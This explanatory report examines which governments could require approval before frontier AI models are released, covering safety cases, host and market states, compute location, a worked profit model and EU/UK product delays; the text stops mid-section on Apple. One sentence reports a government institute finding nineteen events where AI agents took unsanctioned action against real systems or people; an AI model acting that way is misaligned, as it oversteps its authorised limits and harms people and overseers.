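# Which Governments Could Require Approval Before a Frontier AI Model Is Released

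## What pre-approval means and where frontier developers are based

Pre-approval of an AI model means that its developer may not release it until a public authority approves it. The debate mostly concerns frontier models, general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models and sell them across much of the world. Governments have long required approval for new medicines and aircraft. Whether a government could require it for a frontier model depends a good deal on where the developer is based.

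Suppose Australia, which has no frontier developer, passed a law keeping every new frontier model off its market until an official had accepted the developer's safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, could write a safety case for its new model and wait for an answer, launch immediately in other countries and later in Australia (a staggered launch), or never offer the model in Australia. Australian officials could fine a local subsidiary or tell internet providers to block the service, but they could not stop the launch in California, Brazil or Japan. OpenAI would have far fewer ways to avoid an American law with the same wording, because its headquarters, most of its staff and most of the computers it relies on are in the United States.

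### What a safety case contains

Safety cases came out of the energy, petrochemical and transport industries, where regulators once mostly checked designs against fixed rules. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited this approach, because a company could follow every rule without asking whether the whole installation was safe. The reader of a safety case instead assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it is safe.

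Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free online account can use. The claim is that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which they define as a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument is that the model is incapable of causing such harm because it falls short of a "red line" in each dangerous capability that experts have identified. The evidence includes test results, a record of how the experts chose the red lines, a report by outside testers who attacked the model, and a forecast of how much users might improve it after release. The case allows for one year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software. Once the gains exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

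The sketch dates from 2024. An inability argument no longer holds once a model crosses one of the red lines. The developer must then argue that its safeguards work, or that the model will not use its dangerous capabilities. Buhl and colleagues conceded that nobody yet knew how to give reliable assurance of that kind. More recent testing illustrates the difficulty. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026).

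The method itself also has critics, who say that safety cases in older industries give false assurance because a good one is hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether they suit a technology that changes as fast as frontier AI. Even so, their use has been spreading, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists healthcare, high-rise buildings and cars with machine-learning components among the fields that have adopted them.

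Usually the developer writes a safety case, someone reviews it, and someone decides whether to accept it. In frontier AI, the person who decides may work for the developer. Under Google's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company releases a model that has reached certain capability thresholds only after its own "appropriate governance function" finds the safety case adequate. With pre-approval, a public authority would make that decision. Britain's Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 similarly barred operators from running an oil or gas platform until the Health and Safety Executive had accepted its safety case.

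### Notification, testing, recall and approval

News reports about governments "reviewing" AI models can refer to any of four powers, and only one of them is pre-approval.

The weakest power is a right to be notified, which requires the developer to tell an authority things such as how it manages risk or that a serious incident has occurred. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. An official who finds such a filing alarming does not gain the power to block the launch.

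Testing gives the state its own knowledge of the model. Fortune (2025) reported that the AI Security Institute examines frontier models from Google DeepMind and other developers under voluntary agreements. The institute has no statutory mandate, sees the models that companies choose to submit, and cannot require changes based on what it finds. In *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, Hess (2026) described the American framework for evaluating models before release, then close to completion, as voluntary too, but added that it was unclear whether it would be voluntary in practice. A company that expects trouble if it refuses a test may treat the tester's opinion as a condition of release, even if the law does not make it one.

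A recall power lets an authority order a developer to restrict or remove a model that is already on the market. The European Union has such powers over general-purpose models. They work fairly well when a model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch off access. But they are poorly suited to open weights, which are model parameters published for download, because the developer can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

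Approval before release differs from recall mainly in that the model stays off the market until the authority acts. A regulator with a recall power must find a problem, build a case and act while customers are already using the model. Under pre-approval, a slow, understaffed or undecided regulator delays the launch just as a hostile one would. This is why developers object to pre-approval more strongly than to the other three, and why it demands more from the state, which needs staff who can judge a safety case within a reasonable time.

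As of early December 2026, no jurisdiction has a statute that requires a regulator to approve a safety case before a developer releases a frontier model. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China and found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI. Six are in binding law, and two of those apply to the company that built the model: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's framework act. Neither requires official approval before release. The EU's AI Office does assess certain systems built on general-purpose models before they enter the market, but this assessment covers the finished system, not the release of the underlying model. China reviews AI services before they reach the public, but its approval does not depend on a safety case. In the United States, Dario Amodei, chief executive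 of Anthropic, one of the leading developers, was still proposing principles for legislation in November (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements in a category that combines risk mitigation, limits on what a system may do, and control over deployment. That category covers much more than pre-approval, so the share of countries equipped to run an approval regime is presumably smaller.

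### Host states and market states

A host state is a state with legal power over a developer's headquarters, staff, model weights or main computing sites. A market state is one where people buy or use a model whose developer is based elsewhere. The United States is the host state for OpenAI and a market state for any Chinese model that Americans use.

A market state can require a licence for anything sold on its territory, and many tax foreign companies' local sales. But it has no leverage over a company that has decided its market is not worth the trouble. Schwab and colleagues go too far, if taken literally, when they describe the twenty jurisdictions they studied as having to govern models built by companies they "cannot license or tax". Elsewhere in the paper, they write more carefully that these states cannot regulate at the point where a developer creates a model and sets its capabilities.

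The distinction is less sharp in international law than the two terms suggest. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main grounds on which a state may claim jurisdiction. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that occurs on its soil or has substantial effects there. The effects test gives Australia a credible legal claim over a model that harms Australians. Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Several states can therefore have valid claims over the same model. Whether a claim gives a state control depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments. A host state starts with much more enforcement power because it can search an office, seize a server or prosecute a director.

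### Where the developers and their computers are

Five of the leading developers belong to American companies. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates the computing capacity each was using at the end of 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The median estimates are about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 600,000 for SpaceXAI. The margins of error are wide, and Google DeepMind could easily have been using more than OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic keep most of their staff in and around San Francisco, with smaller offices abroad. The main Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, have their headquarters in China.

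OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from American cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so the US government could regulate either developer through its suppliers as well as directly.

The United States also has most of the world's AI computing capacity. An October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the capacity added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes for itself. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) puts the power capacity of AI-oriented data centres at 13.8 gigawatts worldwide in 2024. The United States had 9.2 gigawatts of that, or 67%, with the most in Texas, Virginia and Tennessee. Under the plans that companies have disclosed, the American share would rise to 73% of 48.5 gigawatts by 2030. China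 would be second with 2.5 gigawatts and Britain third with 1.4.

The figures for China are less certain than the others. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese numbers as lower bounds because so little information about China's computing infrastructure is public, and it leaves the country out of its chart of planned sites. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a Chinese total of around 2 million, or about 12% of the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The two estimates come from different methods, so this share is only a rough check, but it is close to the 10% from trade records.

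The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked research institute, puts China ahead, with about 39% of the world's "intelligent computing capacity" compared with 31% for the United States, figures that *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) repeats. The term may cover a wider range of hardware than the chips used for frontier models. If it refers only to those chips, the figures are hard to reconcile with what is known about supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and it estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The dispute matters less than it seems for China's power over its own developers, because Beijing can give orders to a company in Hangzhou whether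 the country has a tenth of the world's chips or a third.

American influence also extends to data centres in other countries. Richardson and colleagues collected 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18% of them, but 48% when weighted by investment. Among projects reported to involve AI, the weighted share was 56%. The data end in 2024 and rest on public announcements, many of which name no operator. Even so, they suggest that if a government pays for a large data centre at home but hires an American company to run it, the US government can still influence that site.

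### Britain, France and Canada

Three countries fit neither category neatly. Britain could count as a host state because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but DeepMind belongs to Google, a Californian company, and Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* places 56.1% of its staff in North America. Schwab and colleagues count Britain among the jurisdictions with no frontier developer, presumably because they look to the parent company. Britain could certainly give orders to the London company and the people who work there, but it is much less clear that it could stop Google from finishing and releasing a model in California with the staff and computers it has there.

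France and Canada have full host-state power over their own developers, Mistral and Cohere, but neither company was at the frontier when Schwab and colleagues closed their data on 30 July 2026. Schwab and colleagues used the threshold in California's law, a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and estimated that both companies fell below it. A French approval rule would therefore bind Mistral, while American developers could keep their more capable models out of France. If Mistral crossed the threshold, France would become a host state in the full sense without changing any law.

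### The claim in two halves

The view that only the United States and China could make frontier developers wait for approval rests on two claims. The first is that a developer can refuse a market state's condition by leaving and carrying on elsewhere. The second is that a developer must comply with its host state, because that state's police and courts can reach its people, model weights and machines.

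Either half could be wrong. The first would fail if a market were so valuable that no developer could afford to leave it, or if enough smaller markets made the same demand together. The second would fail if a developer could move its staff and weights abroad before the host state acted, or could avoid the rule by using a model only inside the company. Even a government with the power described in the second half might have no approval rule, because its legislature has not passed one, no agency is able to judge a safety case, or it does not want to slow down its own companies.

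## When a company complies, delays or leaves

The main reason to doubt that a developer can ignore a market state's rule is the Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread beyond the EU because companies find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere. A manufacturer that changes its product to keep its European customers also sells the new version in Brazil and the United States, because a second production line would cost more. The legal scholar Anu Bradford argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU was the only jurisdiction that could exert this kind of influence on its own across fields from antitrust and privacy to health and the environment.

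If pre-approval worked the same way, a developer would not release a new model anywhere until European officials had accepted its safety case. The EU would then have something close to a host state's power over companies based in San Francisco.

### The conditions for a Brussels effect

Bradford identifies five conditions. The market must be large enough that companies want to stay in it. The state must have regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the institutions to enforce them. Its rules must be stricter than other countries' rules, since a company that already meets a tougher standard has no reason to change. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, who move much less easily than capital. Making a separate version for that market must be impractical or too expensive.

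The EU clearly meets the first condition for most products. In Global Finance's interview *How the European Union Rules the World*, Bradford said few companies can afford to abandon trade with Europe. But a company that stays in Europe may still sell a different product elsewhere.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) describes two decisions a company makes when the EU adopts a new rule. The company first decides whether the EU market is still worth serving. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant version everywhere or keep a second version for other countries. Selling one version everywhere avoids the cost of developing and maintaining two. But customers outside the EU may like the compliant version less, and some compliance costs, such as the wages of human overseers, grow with the number of customers. The company chooses a single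 version if it earns more outside the EU that way.

A paper written in August 2022, when the EU's AI Act was still a draft, estimated Europe's share of the world AI market in three ways to judge whether companies would stay. Europe accounted for about 20% of spending on AI, and the EU accounted for 22% of the software market and 15% of world output. The paper concluded that Europe's share of the AI market was probably at least 15%, enough to keep most large companies there.

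### Where companies were expected to offer separate versions

Whether a company makes one version of a model or two depends largely on how early in development the versions have to diverge. Siegmann and Anderljung call this point a fork. If a rule requires different training data or a more robust training method, the fork comes early, and a company that wants two versions has to train and maintain two models. This is expensive for a general-purpose model, which costs a lot to train and comparatively little to offer to one more customer. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore thought EU requirements could spread beyond the EU through some general-purpose models, if compliance meant changing how developers trained them.

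Making a separate version of a product for one market costs little when the versions split late in development. Tesla met Europe's revised driver-assistance rules with a software update that reduced Autopilot's functions there, and left its cars in other countries unchanged. A company required to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot can add a line of text for European visitors only. Siegmann and Anderljung expected such a notice to spread beyond Europe only if customers elsewhere came to value it or criticised companies for leaving it out.

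They also expected separate versions where products already differed by region, as with credit scoring, electricity supply and many government uses of AI. Foreign technology companies often sell a distinct product in China, so adding another difference there costs little. Where the EU banned a use outright, they mostly expected companies to stop offering the product in Europe but continue elsewhere. Medical devices were the clearest case for a single version, because studies of safety and effectiveness make up a large part of the development cost and companies want to avoid repeating them.

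Siegmann and Anderljung also predicted that some companies would launch in other markets first and take on the cost of entering the EU later, as Meta and Apple have since done with AI products. This mattered to them mainly because it would shrink the European market and so weaken the Brussels effect. The order of launches matters much more for a rule about when a company may release a model.

### Why a release date does not spread

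Pre-approval easily meets some of the five conditions. No jurisdiction has a pre-approval law yet, so the first to pass one would have the strictest rule of this kind. As with other products, market size mainly determines whether the developer stays.

An ordinary product regulator with too few staff misses violations or takes years to punish them. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which found that 98% of major cases referred to Ireland under the EU's data protection law were still unresolved. For the AI Act, the European Commission expected each member state to hire between one and 25 additional people. Under pre-approval, a staff shortage would delay releases and make the market less valuable to the developer.

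Some customers can still use a model after its developer leaves their market. Someone in Paris can use a virtual private network to reach an online service through a computer in another country, and a bank with offices in Frankfurt and New York could move some of its AI work to New York. This undermines the rule's purpose and lets the developer keep some of the revenue it would otherwise lose by leaving.

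Pre-approval fails the last condition. Suppose European officials would approve a model only if the developer removed certain information about pathogens from its training data. The developer probably wouldn't pay for a second training run to restore the information for everyone else, so the safety measure would spread to other countries. Delaying the release in one country doesn't require a second training run, because the developer can offer the same model elsewhere and sort customers by app store or internet address. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the cost of sorting customers to be low and mostly fixed.

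Some of the work that goes into approval could still benefit people elsewhere. A developer that has written a safety case for the EU can show it to officials in Canada with little extra work. If European reviewers find a fault, the developer may feel obliged to fix it worldwide, partly because an American court could ask why it left a known fault in place. Siegmann and Anderljung also raised the possibility that a company might instead keep its European product and risk team separate, so that faults found there would not clearly apply elsewhere. If the model is already on sale in California when the reviewers find the fault, the developer can only fix it there after release.

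### A worked example

This calculation is the report's own illustration. Let *R* be a frontier model's yearly revenue and *m* the fraction left after the costs of running and selling it, so that its yearly profit is *mR*. This excludes training costs because the developer has already spent that money when it decides where to launch. Let *L* be the model's commercial life, *d* the approval delay, and *s* the share of profit that comes from the market with the approval rule. Suppose that profit arrives evenly and that a better model replaces this one on the same date everywhere, so the developer never recovers the profit it loses during the delay.

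A developer that holds the model back worldwide until approval earns *mR*(*L* − *d*). One that leaves the market with the rule earns *mR*(1 − *s*)*L*. One that staggers the launch earns profit for all of *L* elsewhere and for *L* − *d* in that market, for a total of *mR*(*L* − *sd*).

In a hypothetical case, a model earns profit at a rate of $24 billion a year, has a commercial life of six months and would be delayed three months by an approval rule. Without the rule, it would earn $12 billion.

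| Developer's choice | Profit formula | Market with 20% of profit | Market with 2% of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the launch worldwide | *mR*(*L* − *d*) | $6.0 billion | $6.0 billion |
| Abandon the market | *mR*(1 − *s*)*L* | $9.6 billion | $11.76 billion |
| Stagger the launch | *mR*(*L* − *sd*) | $10.8 billion | $11.88 billion |

The developer earns *mRd*(1 − *s*) more from the staggered launch than from the worldwide hold, which is a gain whenever *s* is below 1. Even if one market supplied 90% of the profit, the developer would still gain $0.6 billion by launching elsewhere at once. A market state can therefore delay the launch in its own market but not in the rest of the world, whereas a host state may be able to stop release everywhere.

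These figures leave out the cost of complying. The developer stays only if that cost is less than the difference between staggering the launch and abandoning the market, which is *s*·*mR*(*L* − *d*). That difference is $1.2 billion for the larger market and $0.12 billion for the smaller one.

Paperwork alone would rarely cost that much. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a study for the Commission that estimated a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year. A frontier safety case, with outside testers and expert panels, would cost more, but it would have to cost hundreds of times as much to drive a developer out of the 2% market.

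A small country that copies the EU's heavy fines could drive away the companies it wants to regulate. The draft AI Act allowed fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover for most breaches. Turnover is at least as large as profit, so the maximum fine in this example would be at least $0.96 billion, eight times the ceiling in the smaller market. A developer that saw a one-in-eight chance of paying that fine would do better to leave.

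Slow approval has a similar effect. In the 20% market, the ceiling is $2.0 billion if approval takes one month and $0.4 billion if it takes five. At six months it is zero, because the model is obsolete by then.

A government could try to prevent a staggered launch by refusing to approve any model already on sale elsewhere. The developer would then have to delay its launch worldwide or abandon the market, and delaying is more profitable only if *s* is greater than *d*/*L*. With a three-month delay and a six-month life, the market would need to supply more than half of the profit. With the same six-month life, a market that supplies 20% of the profit could delay the worldwide launch by about five weeks at most, and one that supplies 2% by less than four days. Even for a five-week delay, the government would have to convince the developer that it would permanently deny its own citizens a model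 released elsewhere first.

### How much revenue comes from abroad

A 20% share for the EU is probably too high for at least one major developer, Anthropic. Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a short Chinese news item on the company's filing to sell shares to the public, reports that about a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. To reach 20%, the EU would have had to supply about three-fifths of that foreign revenue, leaving two-fifths for Britain, Japan, India, South Korea and every other country. If it supplied half, its share would be about 17% and the ceiling in the example would fall to $1.0 billion. Siegmann and Anderljung's estimates of 15% to 22% are for the whole AI market, and the EU's share of a single developer's sales can be quite different.

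Revenue is also distributed very differently from use. Malay Mail (2025) reported Anthropic's statement that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude, its AI model, came from outside the United States, with use per person higher in South Korea, Australia and Singapore than in America. But Eastmoney puts subscriptions at less than 20% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, so a government that uses the number of people chatting with Claude in its country to judge what the company would lose by leaving will probably overestimate its bargaining power.

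The assumed profit of $24 billion is harder to check. *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026) reported revenue of $11.5 billion for the second quarter of 2026, or $46 billion a year at that rate. A profit of $24 billion would be 52% of that, within the 50% to 60% margin that Siegmann and Anderljung quote from venture capitalists for the average AI company. But the revenue comes from all of Anthropic's models, and the company had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion. Much of that loss may reflect spending on future models, which is rightly left out of the calculation, but $24 billion is still probably too high for one model. Halving it would halve every profit and ceiling in the example but would not change the order of the three choices.

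### What the calculation leaves out

Governments copy each other's laws, and a developer may resist a rule in a small country because it fears the same rule elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung argue that other governments are more likely to copy whoever regulates first, especially if that government promotes its law abroad. In the example, staying in the 2% market is worth at most $0.12 billion. If markets with a combined 30% of profit adopted the same three-month wait, the developer would lose $1.8 billion on each model. Leaving the small market would then make financial sense if it reduced the chance of that loss by about seven percentage points.

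The fear that other countries will copy the rule therefore gives developers a reason to withdraw, especially from small countries that act first. That reason weakens once several countries have the rule, because a developer would have to give up the revenue from all of them to avoid it. Some companies may even want the rule to spread. Siegmann and Anderljung note that a multinational that already complies with EU law has a reason to lobby for similar laws elsewhere, so that local competitors face the same costs.

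Competition, however, mostly discourages leaving. If OpenAI left a country, Google or Anthropic could sign up its customers, and a business that had rebuilt its software around a rival's model might never return. Leaving is therefore more expensive than the calculation suggests. Competition is an even stronger reason not to delay a release worldwide, because that would give rivals a three-month advantage in every country.

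The pressure from rivals is weaker if they all face the same rule and respond in the same way. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that a few large companies can agree on a common response without any of them falling behind the others, and cite how Google, Facebook and others decided to apply the EU's code on online hate speech worldwide. Under an approval rule, the leading developers could just as well all respond by launching late.

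Concern for its reputation generally gives a company reason to stay and use one standard. Consumer groups criticised Nestlé for following lower standards in some developing countries, and Siegmann and Anderljung thought AI companies especially exposed to such criticism, given a hostile press and employees willing to protest. Official approval can also help sell a product. Customers in Australia and New Zealand treat the CE mark, the label on goods that meet EU rules, as a sign of quality. But in the 20% market, a worldwide hold costs $4.8 billion more than a staggered launch, and a company would have to value its reputation very highly to pay that for one model. Concern for reputation can also discourage a developer from applying at all if it thinks it might fail, since a public refusal could frighten customers in countries that have no approval rule.

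Developers and regulators also deal with each other repeatedly. A company that releases two models a year would need approval twice a year, and if it left the market over one model, it could lose sales of the next several. Its first safety case would probably be the most expensive, because later ones could reuse many of the tests and much of the argument. Both are reasons to stay. But the terms a developer accepts for its first model are likely to become the starting point for the next, so it has a reason to bargain hardest over the first approval, and perhaps to give up one launch in the hope of easier terms later.

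### When a threat to leave is credible

Officials rarely know a developer's profit margin or what compliance would cost it, and the developer has a reason to exaggerate that cost. Some threats to leave will be bluffs, and a government that takes every threat seriously will give up conditions the company would have accepted.

A company's threat to leave is credible when it would earn more by leaving than by complying. Officials can't observe this directly, but it is more likely if the country supplies little of the company's revenue or if approval would take up much of the model's life. It is also more likely if the company faces risks that are no smaller in a small market, such as fines on worldwide turnover or having its model copied. A past withdrawal is further evidence, although the company may have left partly to make later threats more believable.

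Withholding a new model is easier than removing one that hospitals and banks already use. Removal would anger paying customers, could mean refunding subscribers and might breach contracts. A developer that has never offered a model in the country avoids these problems. Sales through other companies also make leaving harder. Eastmoney reports that about 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 went through partners such as Amazon and Google. A government could put pressure on those partners, which have much larger businesses to protect.

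Long-term commitments to computing suppliers can also weaken a company's threat to leave a country. According to Deutscher, the June draft of Anthropic's prospectus showed plans to spend $518 billion on computing infrastructure over ten years, with 80% of it under contracts that the company can't cancel or must pay for even if it doesn't use the capacity. If Anthropic left a country, it would lose the revenue from that country and still owe its suppliers. This matters less when computing capacity is scarce, because the company could use its chips to serve customers elsewhere and might lose almost nothing by leaving.

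The government's threat must be credible too. To withhold approval, the government must be willing to leave its citizens and businesses without the new model while foreign competitors use it. This is easier when another developer offers an approved model of similar quality. A developer with a clear lead can therefore make a stronger threat to leave than one with close rivals, even if both would lose the same revenue.

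Large technology companies can also make smaller threats. A company that earns billions from advertising or phones in Europe is unlikely to leave the whole market over an AI rule, but it can withhold one AI feature and keep selling everything else. Officials have good reason to believe this threat because carrying it out would cost the company little.

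## AI products delayed or withheld from the EU and Britain

Europeans have waited longer than Americans for quite a few AI products, and some have never been released there. The most complete count is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), a report by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of large language models (the type of AI behind chatbots) by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026.

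The researchers looked for models released in the United States that reached the EU or Britain later or not at all. For each one, they searched public sources for the most likely explanation and assigned a primary cause, though there could be others.

The researchers found that the companies had delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in Britain (about 26). These add up to nearly the 68 cases in the report, so a release held back from both places apparently counts as two cases. The researchers attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation. Nine had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing capacity, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready.

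Meta had the highest overall rate of delayed or withheld releases, with about 26% in the EU and about 15% in Britain. The combined EU rate for the other three companies must therefore have been below 11%.

Few of the late releases involved the best model available at the time. The researchers identified the top model at each point using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Britain never had to wait for the top model, and the EU waited only once, for the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic released the model on 4 March 2024 and opened the app to people in the EU 71 days later, on 14 May, the day after OpenAI announced a strong rival, GPT-4o. European software developers could build products on Claude 3 Opus during the delay, because Anthropic gave them access through its programming interface on the same day as Americans.

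### Data protection law as the main cause

The main legal obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training a model with personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal ground for using information about identifiable people. Developers train language models on very large collections of text and images, many of which contain such information. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced greater barriers than text models, probably because a face or voice can identify someone even without a name.

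The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any release. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reported their warning that enforcement of the Act could still create barriers. The GDPR began to apply in May 2018, a month before the study period starts, so the study contains a great deal of evidence about it. The AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and covered only the last ten of the study's 96 months. The Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the study period ended, so the study contains no evidence about how developers behave when the Act carries penalties.

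Data protection law can delay a launch even though no official has to approve it. Google launched its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and planned to bring it to the EU in June. The Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google because the company's European base is in Dublin, objected that it had not received a detailed briefing or an assessment of the privacy risks. Google postponed the launch to 13 July and gave users more information and more control over their data. It also promised the commission a report three months after the launch. The commission had no general power to approve chatbots, but it could investigate Google after launch. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, so Google had good reason to wait.

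Britain kept the GDPR almost unchanged when it left the EU, yet it received more models on time. The researchers attribute this to the EU enforcing the law more aggressively and to European regulators being slow to explain how it applies to language models. If developers mainly avoided markets too small to justify the cost of compliance, Britain, as the smaller market, should have lost more models than the EU.

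Delays have also become less common, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or Britain. The report suggests this is because the companies have turned from research organisations into commercial ones, with larger legal departments and more to gain from selling everywhere, and because regulators have clarified how data protection law applies to AI. The notable restrictions in those months affected models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber, which the companies gave only to selected organisations. The report concludes that American national security concerns may now limit Europe's access more than European regulation does, and it cites the US export controls that led Anthropic to pull two models.

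### What the count leaves out

The figure of 56 regulatory cases is uncertain because companies rarely publish the internal discussions behind a launch date. A company with an unfinished product would often rather blame a regulator, so public sources may overstate the role of regulation. They may also understate it, since a company worried about an investigation may prefer not to mention its legal doubts. The researchers call their attributions tentative, and their report has not been formally peer reviewed.

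The count also gives every release equal weight. Withholding a minor variant adds as much to the total as withholding a flagship model, and a week's delay can count the same as a model that never arrives. The 11% figure therefore measures how often Europeans missed a release, not how much they lost.

The study compares Europe with the United States, so it misses any effect of European regulation that is the same in both places. This is a more serious limit for the question of pre-approval. If a developer held a model back everywhere while its lawyers dealt with European law, the model would appear to have reached Europe on time. The same would be true if the developer changed the model for all its customers to satisfy a European regulator.

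The study also leaves out Apple, which has twice withheld AI features from European iPhones. Markeviciute notes in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that companies blame the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the AI Act and data protection rules for late launches, depending on the product. Apple blames the DMA, which requires the largest platforms to open some functions to rivals. Because the study counts only model releases by four other companies, it would miss nearly all of the DMA's effect on Apple.

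### Meta's Llama models

Meta told European users in May 2024 that it would train AI models on their public Facebook and Instagram posts. It relied on "legitimate interests" rather than consent. This legal ground in the GDPR lets a company use personal data if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. Users could object by filling in a form. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in eleven countries, and in June Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission.

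A month later Meta told the news site Axios that it would not release its next multimodal Llama model in the EU. A multimodal model can work with images or sound as well as text. Meta blamed an "unpredictable" regulatory environment and said its concern was the GDPR, not the AI Act. It still offered Europeans its text-only model, Llama 3.1, whose largest version was then among the most capable models with open weights. It also planned to release the multimodal model in Britain, where data protection law was nearly the same but Meta saw less uncertainty.

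Meta wanted permission to train its models on Europeans' posts and a consistent answer from the EU's many data protection authorities. It complained that it had briefed regulators months in advance and received little feedback, then faced a pause and dozens of questions after it announced the plan. It also argued that a model trained without European data would serve Europeans badly because it would know less about their languages and culture. In September 2024, Meta, Spotify, Ericsson and other companies published an open letter asking for quick, clear and consistent decisions.

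Meta released its first multimodal Llama models, part of Llama 3.2, that same month. The licence gave no rights in them to people living in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there, except as users of finished products. An American company could therefore offer customers in Paris an app built with the models, but a Parisian start-up could not legally build the same app. Llama 4, released in April 2025, had the same exclusion, and because all its models were multimodal, developers based in the EU had no licence to use any of them.

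The exclusion cost Meta very little because it trained one set of models for the whole world and only added a paragraph to its terms. Siegmann and Anderljung expected this kind of late, inexpensive split between versions to prevent EU rules from spreading. Anyone in Europe could still find a copy of the weights online, so the exclusion mostly kept out companies that took care to read the licence.

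Meta later released some of its AI products in Europe. Its chatbot, Meta AI, reached the EU in March 2025, about a year and a half after launching in the United States. It offered only text chat at first, and Meta said it had not trained the underlying model on EU users' data.

The dispute over training data ended mostly in Meta's favour. In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, for a common position. In December the board published an opinion accepting that legitimate interests could justify training an AI model if the company passed a test of necessity and balance. Meta began training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025, nearly a year after the pause. By then it had improved its notices, made the objection form easier to use and added measures to remove identifying details. A court in Cologne refused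 a consumer group's request to stop the training.

Meta got the data, and the regulators obtained better safeguards and a long delay. The text of the GDPR did not change. Withholding Llama probably had little effect on the outcome, because national regulators disagreed about AI training and would have needed a common position for Google and OpenAI in any case. The closest thing to a change in the law is the Digital Omnibus, a package that would make EU data rules easier for AI developers to follow. Markeviciute reported that the European Parliament was considering it in mid-2026. Meta was one of many companies that had asked for such changes.

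Britain resolved the same dispute much faster. Meta had also paused its British plans in June 2024 and resumed them that September, after simplifying its objection form at the request of the Information Commissioner's Office. The regulator said that it had not approved Meta's plan and that Meta remained responsible for showing that it complied with the law. This is close to the opposite of pre-approval, because British officials let the work go ahead and kept their power to act later.

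### Apple Intelligence

Apple's disputes with the EU concern competition. Under the DMA, the companies that control the largest platforms are "gatekeepers" and must give rivals the same access to certain functions that their own services have. Apple is a gatekeeper for the iPhone and iPad operating systems. If Apple's assistant can read a user's messages and act inside other apps, a rival assistant may be entitled to do the same.

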